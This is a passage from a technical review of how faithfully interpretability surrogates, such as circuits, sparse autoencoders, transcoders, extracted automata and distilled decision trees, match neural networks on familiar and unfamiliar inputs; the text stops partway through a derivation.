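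The gap also depended on the kind of character. With 16 of the 64 dimensions kept, it was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. The worst case for repeated names came from one head in the last layer. Simplifying that head alone reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on an unseen language.

This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Friedman and colleagues call predictions made this way "algorithmic" because the model has to use one particular feature precisely. The model can often guess a keyword from several nearby clues, so simplifying one head affects keyword predictions less.

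These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, where any disagreement is a mistake by the simplified model, so they can't show whether the simplified model overstates the original's accuracy. On characters that the original got wrong, agreement was lower overall, but the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

Another experiment used SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a model translates into a sequence of actions. No noticeable gap appeared when the test combined a familiar verb, "jump", with other words in new ways. Earlier work found that models that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the training data probably suit it too. A small but consistent gap appeared when the test sequences were longer than those in training.

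### Brackets in larger models

Friedman and colleagues caution that they studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying several at once could cause larger differences. Larger models may also match brackets differently.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters close one to four brackets in a line of code. They found many components that each promote an answer, most of them reliable for only one number of brackets, rather than a single head that does the matching. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate for exactly one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and one for all four. That last head was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. A surrogate built from it alone would overstate the model's ability, much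 as one-hot attention does.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no settled way to decide which findings carry over from one model to another. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, attention heads that attend to the previous token developed similarly during training, but their locations in the network were less consistent. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that recovers short symbolic programs from transformers that generalise to longer inputs, but its evidence comes only from small models trained on formal problems.

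### Circuits tested on other inputs

Studies of larger models more often simplify them by removing parts. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, or the connections between them, that is supposed to perform a task by itself. To test a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of everything else with uninformative values and check whether the model still behaves the same.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using one version of a task, then tested them on another version. The versions differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. A circuit scored 1 if it favoured the right answer over a wrong one as strongly, on average, as the full model did. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in one direction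 for 86 and in neither for 7.

One task involved remembering which object was in which box. For one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect its results. In another task, which involved continuing repeated sequences, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

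Finding a circuit on a mixture of inputs can raise its score without making it easier to understand. In one of the larger models, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.70, but most of its connections appeared in one single-task circuit but not the other, so it covered both tasks largely by combining two mechanisms.

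Average scores of this kind can also hide failures on particular inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". When the components outside each circuit were replaced in one standard way, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand scored 0.956 on the usual average measure but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

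These rates imply that fidelity would fall sharply on any distribution where the model makes more mistakes. In one test set, GPT-2 was wrong on only 225 of 26,000 prompts, so the hand-identified circuit would agree with it almost 99% of the time. If the model were wrong on 29% of prompts and the circuit's two rates stayed the same, agreement would be 0.71 × 0.995 + 0.29 × 0.152, or about 0.75. Since the test allows only two answers, the circuit would then be right about 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the model.

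An error rate of 29% is realistic. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the sentences for this task.

Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of attention head and position that the hand-identified circuit had left out. On new prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. The omitted parts had contributed mainly to the model's mistakes.

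Image classifiers provide a more extreme case. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found a separate circuit for each class of image, keeping only components that a search selected consistently across random subsets of the data. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, these circuits were 94% accurate, while the full network was 7% accurate. They present this as evidence that the circuits generalise better. But the circuits describe the network very poorly, since the two must disagree on at least 87% of the images.

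The test is also lenient, because it runs each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on photographs of crocodiles. The certificate guarantees that the selected components stay the same after a small change to the dataset used to find them, but not that the circuit agrees with the network.

Finding the same components on different inputs is weak evidence that a circuit will transfer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each prompt and found that a median of 88.6% of a circuit's attention heads and larger blocks recurred in most prompts for the same task. But with one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Individual neurons recurred far less often, with a median of 3.9%. Franco,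 Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that a model could use the same components in several languages but pass different signals between those components.

More encouragingly, *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that removing a circuit found on one set of questions also reduced accuracy on three other datasets, and by more than removing a random circuit did. This shows that the circuit matters on those datasets, but not that the circuit alone would give the model's answers.

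### Checking the mechanism on each new input

A mechanism found on familiar inputs can be useful even if it does not always operate on new ones, as long as we can detect when it does not. Huang and colleagues start with a variable that a model is known to compute for a task, such as which of two names to output. For each new prompt, they copy the model's internal value of that variable into its processing of familiar prompts and check whether the outputs change as expected. If the outputs do not, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is wrong.

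They scored each method by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On the task with two names, the score for the model's own confidence fell from 0.935 to 0.767 when the language of the names changed, while their method scored 0.997. Their method did best on 8 of 10 shifts. Its advantage was smaller where the mechanism was only partly known. On exam questions with distracting text added, it scored 0.81 against 0.77.

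The method predicts only whether the model is right, and a surrogate is supposed to do more than that. An internal pattern can also be a good predictor without being part of the mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule small models would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when the models did not directly use those patterns to apply the rule. The reverse problem is whether a surrogate whose outputs match the model's has also learned the same mechanism. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is still an open question for replacement models built from learned features.

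## Replacement models for language models on unfamiliar text

A replacement model swaps parts of a language model for newly trained layers whose units are easier to name, whereas a circuit keeps some of the model's own parts and removes the rest. Researchers then study the replacement in place of the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacement models for two language models at the AI company Anthropic. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original in 50% of test cases.

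### Layers with units that people can name

Besides its attention step, each layer of a transformer usually has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The lists of numbers they produce, known as activations, are hard to read because one number often reflects many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of learned features:

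z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂ and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

A transcoder has a similar form, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model kept the original model's attention steps.

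### What the 50% match covers

The test text came from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text, excluding its books. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes very easy tokens, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher. It also removes the original model's mistakes, so the figure can't show whether the replacement model makes the same ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still gives about 50% as the match rate for full replacement.

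The transcoder's average reconstruction error was much smaller, at about 11.5%. One reason for the gap is that the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations. In the replacement model, it receives activations that its own earlier outputs have altered, and errors can build up from layer to layer. The activations inside a replacement model are therefore shifted even when the text is familiar. A surrogate controller has the same problem when its mistakes lead it into states that the network never reaches.

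Studies of SAEs usually replace the activations at a single layer and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *SAEBench* (2025) defines a related score, loss recovered, as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the original model's loss, H* the loss with the SAE in place, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeros do so much damage that a high score is easy to reach. If H is 2.4, H₀ is 12 and H* is 2.9, the score is 0.95, yet the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by 39%. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite a case in which an SAE with 16 million features raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

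Both scores depend on the actual text, not the original model's predictions, so they measure the drop in accuracy rather than fidelity itself. Two models can have the same loss but choose different tokens.

### An exact match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study how the original model answers a particular prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record the transcoder's error at each layer and position, e = y − ŷ, where y is the MLP's true output and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate. They then add e back as a constant and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. Each layer's output is then ŷ + e = y, so the local model gives exactly the same answer as the original.

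Arithmetic guarantees this match, so it doesn't measure the quality of the features. A transcoder whose features were never active would match just as well, because e would equal y. If the first prompt's correction were reused on a second prompt, the output would be right only if the transcoder made the same error on both. Calculating a new correction requires running the original on the second prompt, so the local model can't predict what the original will do there.

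Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They tested this by making the same change to the internal activations of the local model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

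The share of the answer that depends on the corrections is a more useful figure than the local model's match, which was exact in both of the following cases. For a sentence about interviews with patent examiners, about 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from corrections. For a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was a correction. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused, and suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unusual.

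Corrections also matter when comparing match rates, because a replacement model that kept its corrections would score close to 100% whatever its features were like. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original model 98.7% of the time, on 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task. Prompts from one task may be much easier to match than varied text.

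### Other languages and specialised subjects

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have large errors on unfamiliar text. They hope that training on broad data reduces this risk, but they report only one match rate for their mixed sample. There are few direct measurements of this effect. The most important missing measurement is the next-token match rate of the same full replacement model, reported separately for English prose, code, chat and other languages. The closest evidence comes from SAEs at a single layer.

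*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes an early comparison across different parts of the Pile. The SAEs added the least loss on mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The paper's explanation is that the mathematics text is formulaic and the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on educational web pages, using activations from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on other text. They also tested a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the explained variance they report, which is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

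| Test text | SAE for Qwen2.5-7B | SAE for Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

The Qwen SAE lost 37% of its explained variance on Russian, while the Llama SAE lost 2%. The loss of fidelity on unfamiliar languages therefore varies, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the SAE's training. In six other languages, the Qwen SAE's explained variance ranged from 0.568 for Dutch to 0.348 for Japanese. Like R-squared, explained variance depends on how widely the activations vary on each kind of text, so part of a drop may come from less varied activations rather than larger errors.

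The drop on Russian seems serious, judging by the loss. When Koriagin and colleagues added a second, smaller SAE that learned to predict the first one's errors on Russian text, Qwen's loss on Russian fell from 4.716 to 2.060. Unless Qwen predicts text better with the improved reconstruction than with its own activations, the first SAE had added at least 2.66 to the loss, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by at least 93%. For chemistry, where explained variance was also low, the same calculation gives a minimum increase of only 0.17.

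The second SAE raised explained variance on Russian to 0.725 and left the score on general text unchanged. Retraining the whole first SAE raised explained variance on chemistry from 0.571 to 0.837 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.448. Both methods require text from the new domain in advance, and Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each.

O'Neill and colleagues argue for training SAEs on one subject from the start. Their SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance on medical text than the Gemma Scope SAEs. They put all the text into a uniform format, so some of the gain may come from the format rather than the subject. The chemistry result also suggests that a specialised SAE could do badly outside its subject.

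Results can vary even within one field. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used SAEs to reconstruct the numerical summaries of text that a search system compares. With 64 active features, search scores fell by about 10% on one medical collection and 37% on a set of biology questions, but rose by 10% on another medical collection. A perfect reconstruction would have left the scores unchanged, so the rise also reflects reconstruction error.

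In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) sampled training activations equally from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese so that the features would not favour a dominant language. Because all five languages are in the training distribution, this design leaves open how well the transcoders would work on a sixth language.

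### From web text to chat

Companies usually train a base model on general text and then train it further to hold conversations. *Gemma Scope* tested whether SAEs trained on the base model still work after this second step. It inserted SAEs from either the base model or the chat model into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and measured the loss on 1,024 responses that the chat model had written. The base model's SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the chat model's own SAEs did.

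This is good evidence that SAEs still work when the model changes, but weaker evidence that they still work when the text changes. The chat model's SAEs were trained on the same general documents as the base model's, with chat markers added, so neither set was trained on real conversations. The base model's SAEs also did worse when measured by reconstruction error than by loss. The researchers suggest that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token.

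Those features can still be the ones people care about. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a direction in the activations of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat linked to refusing requests. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on chat data, using the chat model's activations for both, so only the text differed. The SAE trained on the Pile could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few meaningful features, while the one trained on chat data did better. A small average increase in loss on chat could easily hide this gap, because refusals affect few tokens.

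Google has since released separate SAEs and transcoders for the base and chat versions of its Gemma 3 models (model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*), so users no longer have to assume that one set works for both.

A change in the kind of task can reduce faithfulness more than a change from base model to chat model. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that takes both images and text. Loss recovered was fairly good on held-out data similar to the training data, which was mostly image captions. On multiple-choice questions about images, replacing the activations for image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing all activations lowered it to near chance and made the answers incoherent. *Line of Sight* attributes this drop to the shift from captions to questions. However, the two tests also used different measures, and loss recovered is the more lenient one, so the SAEs may have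 been less faithful on captions than they seemed.

### Similar scores from different features

SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well may still have learned different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Reconstruction was often close to its best with far less than the full data, but the features kept changing. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

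The training text can also affect how consistently SAEs learn the same features, though the effect varies by model. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For Pythia 2.8B, a pair shared 29% of its features after training on text that the model had written, and 13% after training on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, pairs shared only 9% to 11%, whether they trained on the model's own text or on either of two web collections.

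Cho and colleagues also tested SAEs on five datasets, including some the SAEs had not been trained on. SAEs trained on the Pile, a broad text collection, added about as much loss as those trained on text the model had generated, but SAEs trained on FineWeb, a broad collection of web text, added more. Training on broad web text therefore does not guarantee good transfer.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared simple classifiers on eight datasets with altered test prompts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features often did worse than those that used the raw activations, although named features might be expected to hold up better when the text changes. The test measured how useful the features are for classification, not how well a replacement model matches the original.

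### Signs that text is unfamiliar

An SAE can fail on a text even when its training data included every concept in that text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a small artificial example in which the training data leave out certain combinations of known concepts. The SAE could not reconstruct the missing combinations, even with the true concepts supplied during training. A slower method, which searches for the best set of features for each input instead of calculating them in one step, recovered all the missing combinations.

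In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) use the failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect unfamiliar text. They trained a small language model and its SAEs on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos. When every word had a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more features than on clean text. They propose a score that rises when reconstruction error is large or normally rare features become active.

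Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text makes the language model itself use irrelevant concepts. Results for Llama 3.1 8B fit this view: typos in 5% of the words in exam questions lowered its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and its SAE used more features as typos increased. But an SAE trained on few typos might also need extra features to approximate activations that the model handles well, so counting active features can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the loss the SAE adds on clean and misspelt versions of the same text would help, because a larger increase on the misspelt version would suggest that the SAE is failing.

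## Automata and exact copies: searching for disagreement instead of sampling for it

The tests described so far run a surrogate and a network on collected inputs, so they can only reveal disagreements on those inputs. Another approach is to search for an input where the two differ. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this for recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called the state, after each symbol. The networks they studied accept or reject a string based on the final state.

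The surrogate is a finite automaton. It also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of states. A rule determines the next state from the current state and the symbol, and each state is labeled accept or reject. A person can draw a small automaton as a diagram and trace any string through it.

### The learning loop

Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. It repeats these steps:

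1. Run the network on chosen strings and record which ones it accepts.
2. Build the smallest automaton that fits the record.
3. Search for a string on which the automaton and the network differ.
4. If the search finds one, use it to choose more strings and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

Step 3 is the hard part, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's possible states into a few regions and treat each region as a single state. This produces a second, rougher automaton, which a program can easily compare with the proposed one. When the two automata classify a string differently, the program runs the network on that string to find out which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a genuine counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, some region contains network states that lead to different classifications, so the program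 splits that region and searches again.

### Errors behind a perfect test score

In one experiment, Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. In 1.6 seconds, the search found that the network also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search then found two similar errors, "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds.

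The search finds strings on which the network and the automaton disagree, so the network may be right on some of them. Of the seven strings found here, the network was wrong on three and right on four. The search also did not produce a useful surrogate. After about three minutes, the proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could match this network.

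The test set did not reveal these errors because it came from the same source as the training set, which consisted of valid addresses and altered versions of them. The shortest valid address from the generator that Weiss and colleagues describe has nine characters, so producing "25.net" would take at least three deletions, including the @ sign.

Uniform random sampling can miss errors that affect only a small share of strings. With 38 possible symbols, there are about 3 billion six-character strings. Suppose the network wrongly accepted every string made of two letters or digits followed by ".net". There are only 1,296 of these, so it would take an average of 2.3 million random six-character strings to find one.

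If two models agree on all of n test inputs drawn at random from a distribution, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 3/n of that distribution. For 2,000 inputs, that is 0.15%. The inputs on which they disagree could still be common in another distribution.

A search can find rare inputs because it constructs them. Weiss and colleagues showed this with strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Each automaton L* built was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample made the next automaton correct one level deeper. They compared the search with random sampling, giving each 400 seconds. GRU and LSTM are two common types of recurrent network, and fidelity is an automaton's agreement with the network on the network's training strings.

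| Network | Fidelity, search | Fidelity, sampling | Depth, search | Depth, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Even the better automata were reliable only to depth 8, although the training strings went to depth 11. They disagreed with the networks on about nine of some 44,600 strings, which suggests that few of those strings were nested more deeply. Fidelity could be much lower on a test set of deeply nested strings.

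### When the search finds nothing

If the search ends without a counterexample, the proposed automaton matches the rough one. Weiss and colleagues point out that this does not prove the proposed automaton equivalent to the network, because both automata may differ from it. In one of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the search accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In 36 of the 54, the extracted automaton was the same one that defined the network's training task.

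Sampling is therefore still a useful check after a search. For GRU networks trained on languages with three-letter alphabets, the automata matched the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings at every length tested, from 10 to 1,000 letters.

The same kind of search can look for violations of a stated requirement. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this search found misclassified inputs faster than random sampling did. It also often found a loop in the automaton, and repeating the looped part of the string any number of times gives a whole family of errors.

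### Uniform inputs and real data

Some models, such as random forests, have functionally equivalent surrogates, so there is no disagreement to find. Each split in a forest compares one feature with a threshold, so together the splits cut the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same output throughout each box. A single decision tree can reproduce all the boxes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to find the smallest such tree. They also proved that checking whether a given tree equals a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

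*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) measured the fidelity of random forest copies both on 3,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space and on held-out real data. The forests were trained on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset that covers 5,278 people and has five features.

Uniform fidelity estimates how much of the input space the two models agree on. It gives every combination of feature values equal weight, including combinations that no real person has. Fidelity on the test data estimates the share of real defendants for whom the models give the same prediction.

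One approximate copy of a 100-tree forest scored 1.00 on uniform inputs and 0.98 on test data. The test set had about 1,056 people, so the copy disagreed with the forest on roughly 20 of them.

Uniform fidelity can be higher than fidelity on real data when real people are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose two models disagree only on people with exactly two prior convictions, and the permitted values run from 0 to 39. Uniform fidelity is then 39/40, or 0.975. If 10% of real defendants have two prior convictions, fidelity on real data is 0.90. Extending the permitted range to 79 would raise uniform fidelity to 0.988 without changing the models or their fidelity on real data.

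Khouna and colleagues prefer the uniform figure for measuring how well a copy matches over the whole space, and they found that the two figures usually follow the same trends. The test-data figure is more relevant to someone explaining decisions about defendants, at least until the population changes.

The exact copies scored 1.00 on both measures for all five forest sizes because they match the forest on every permitted input. Several approximate copies also scored 1.00 on both measures after rounding, so a score of 1.00 does not prove that a copy is exact. The proof has to come from how the copy was built.

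### The size of an exact copy

An exact copy can be too large to read. If a forest splits each of five features at ten thresholds, it can divide the input space into 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes, and in the worst case a single tree needs a leaf for each. Large forests are often redundant, so the smallest exact tree may have far fewer leaves.

Small neural networks can also be converted exactly. In a network of ReLU units, a hidden unit is on when its weighted sum is positive. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation up to the output layer is a linear formula. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) used this to turn networks into multivariate decision trees that check each hidden unit in turn. Each test in a multivariate tree compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold.

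Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with two hidden layers of five units each. The converted models had 100% fidelity on all 20 tasks, while ordinary trees fitted to the networks' outputs averaged between 85% and nearly 100%, depending on the task.

Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible on-off patterns, and each extra unit doubles the number. Many patterns are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. The trees averaged 10 to 282 rules, with 9 to 11 inequalities in each.

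Even a few of these rules are hard to read. On breast-cancer data with 30 measurements per patient, one rule with 11 inequalities can contain 341 numbers, while the entire network has only 191. Another method in the same study produced about 3 rules for this task instead of 11, each with fewer inequalities, and still matched the network on 96.7% of test cases. The second method's tree may be more useful to someone who wants to understand the network.

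The low rule counts also raise a doubt about whether the match is exact for every possible input. With 30 inputs, the five units in the first layer can normally produce all 32 on-off patterns, and a full-length rule covers only one pattern. An average of 11 rules therefore leaves some patterns out. These patterns may occur only for inputs outside the permitted range, or Nguyen and colleagues may have pruned them from the trees. If they were pruned, the trees match the networks on the test data but not on every possible input. The evidence is stronger for two tasks in which a simulated sheepdog herds sheep, because the researchers tested random states within the limits of the environment and again found 100% fidelity.

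### A guarantee for the distribution sampled

When an exact copy is impractical, a random sample can still provide a guarantee about fidelity. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2025) extracted decision trees from four language models based on BERT, an early transformer. The models filled in "he" or "she" in sentences that gave a person's period of birth, location and occupation.

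PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the simplest case, the tree matches the model on all m inputs drawn at random from a distribution D. If H is the set of trees the method could have produced and

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's fidelity on D is at least 1 − ε. To see why, consider a tree whose fidelity is below 1 − ε. It matches all m inputs with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such tree in H does so is therefore less than |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most δ when m is this large.

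With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, Ozaki and colleagues calculated that 329 sentences were enough to guarantee a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence for trees with 18 splits. That number may be too low because they take the number of trees with n splits on 22 features to be n²². This formula gives only one tree with a single split, although there are 22 features to split on. Counting every shape of tree and every choice of features raises the requirement to about 390.

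The theorem holds for any distribution D, but the sample must come from D and the guarantee applies only to D. Suppose the sentences are drawn uniformly, so that each of the eight occupations appears in 12.5% of them. A tree that disagreed with the model on every sentence about boxers could still have a fidelity of 87.5%, well within the guarantee, but its fidelity would be zero on a set of sentences only about boxers.

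Ozaki and colleagues note that generating extra inputs for particular nodes during extraction, as TREPAN does, would change the distribution being sampled, so the guarantee would need a new analysis.

In this case, it is simpler to run the model and the tree on every possible sentence, because five periods, nine locations and eight occupations make only 360. This takes about as much work as testing the sample and finds every disagreement. One can then use the results to calculate fidelity exactly for any mix of those sentences.

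### Proofs over a bounded region

Checking every input is impossible when features are continuous, but a proof can cover a whole region at once. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) compares a neural network with a pruned version of itself, which is smaller but not readable. The method starts with a box of inputs and calculates limits on each network's outputs and on the difference between them. These limits may be wider than necessary, but they always contain every possible value. If they are tight enough to rule out a disagreement, the proof is complete for that box. Otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again.

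Proving that two networks always choose the same class is difficult in practice, and Teuber and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, so known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. On large input regions, the two networks also usually disagree somewhere. Pruning shifts the boundary between classes slightly, and inputs between the old and new boundaries get different answers.

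They therefore prove the weaker claim that the networks agree wherever the original network's confidence meets a threshold. On networks that classify particle collisions, their tool completed 77 such proofs, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. For three networks, neither tool could prove agreement below a confidence of 0.9999999, so the proofs for those networks guarantee very little.

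Unlike a PAC guarantee, such a proof still holds when the input distribution changes. If 90% of a new population falls inside the region and above the confidence threshold, fidelity on that population is at least 0.90. A user can also check whether the proof covers a particular input by running only the original network. Extending this to readable surrogates would take more work, because the method is fast only because it compares two networks with similar weights, layer by layer.

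Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver to check simple programs proposed as explanations of parts of language models. A solver either proves a logical claim or finds a counterexample. One program was supposed to describe how a circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which they differed.

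Somani also verified a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small on all 1,280 prompts in a stated set. To make this possible, he replaced part of the model's attention with a short program, so the proof applies to the altered model, and only on those prompts. He reports a counterexample outside the set.

His attempts to find exact circuits without such changes show the same tradeoff between exactness and size as the tree copies do. A circuit for choosing closing brackets was exact on the 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later version was exact on all 512 new prompts, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

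Researchers can also prove a property of the surrogate alone, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes safety checks on a decision tree that matches the neural policies of a group of agents on 97.9% of decisions. The paper states that its guarantees concern an abstraction rather than the policies. It suggests that users can repeat the safety check for new starting positions without extracting a new tree. Before applying the result to the policies, they would need to measure the tree's fidelity again on the states reached from those positions.

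## House-price networks: fidelity that holds while relative accuracy reverses

Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate matches the network, so it can stay the same on a new population while both models become less accurate. In the 2026 revision of *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh describes a network that predicts house prices and a linear surrogate for it. In high-income areas, the surrogate matched the network about as well as it had on familiar data, but the network had become less accurate than the surrogate.

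The data come from the 1990 US census. They cover 20,640 block groups, small areas that typically hold 600 to 3,000 people, according to Inria's *The California housing dataset*. The task is to predict a block group's median house value from eight features, including median income, the age of the houses, latitude and longitude.

Eshbaugh trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on the middle 80% of block groups by income, then fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The table shows both models' results for this middle range, the 10% of block groups with the lowest incomes and the 10% with the highest. Fidelity is the R-squared of the formula's predictions against the network's outputs. Errors are root-mean-square differences from the true house values, apparently in the dataset's units of $100,000.

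| Income group | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error | Surrogate minus network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 | −0.086 |

Between the middle and the highest incomes, fidelity rose slightly, while the network's error grew by 79% and the surrogate's by only 17%. Stable fidelity was therefore not evidence that the network was still accurate, or still more accurate than the surrogate.

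Fidelity was also a poor indicator of rising error in the lowest group. It fell by more than half there, but the network's error rose by only 6% and the surrogate's error fell.

### Why a close match can help or hurt accuracy

Write y for the true value, f for the network's prediction and g for the surrogate's. The squared errors of the two models are related by

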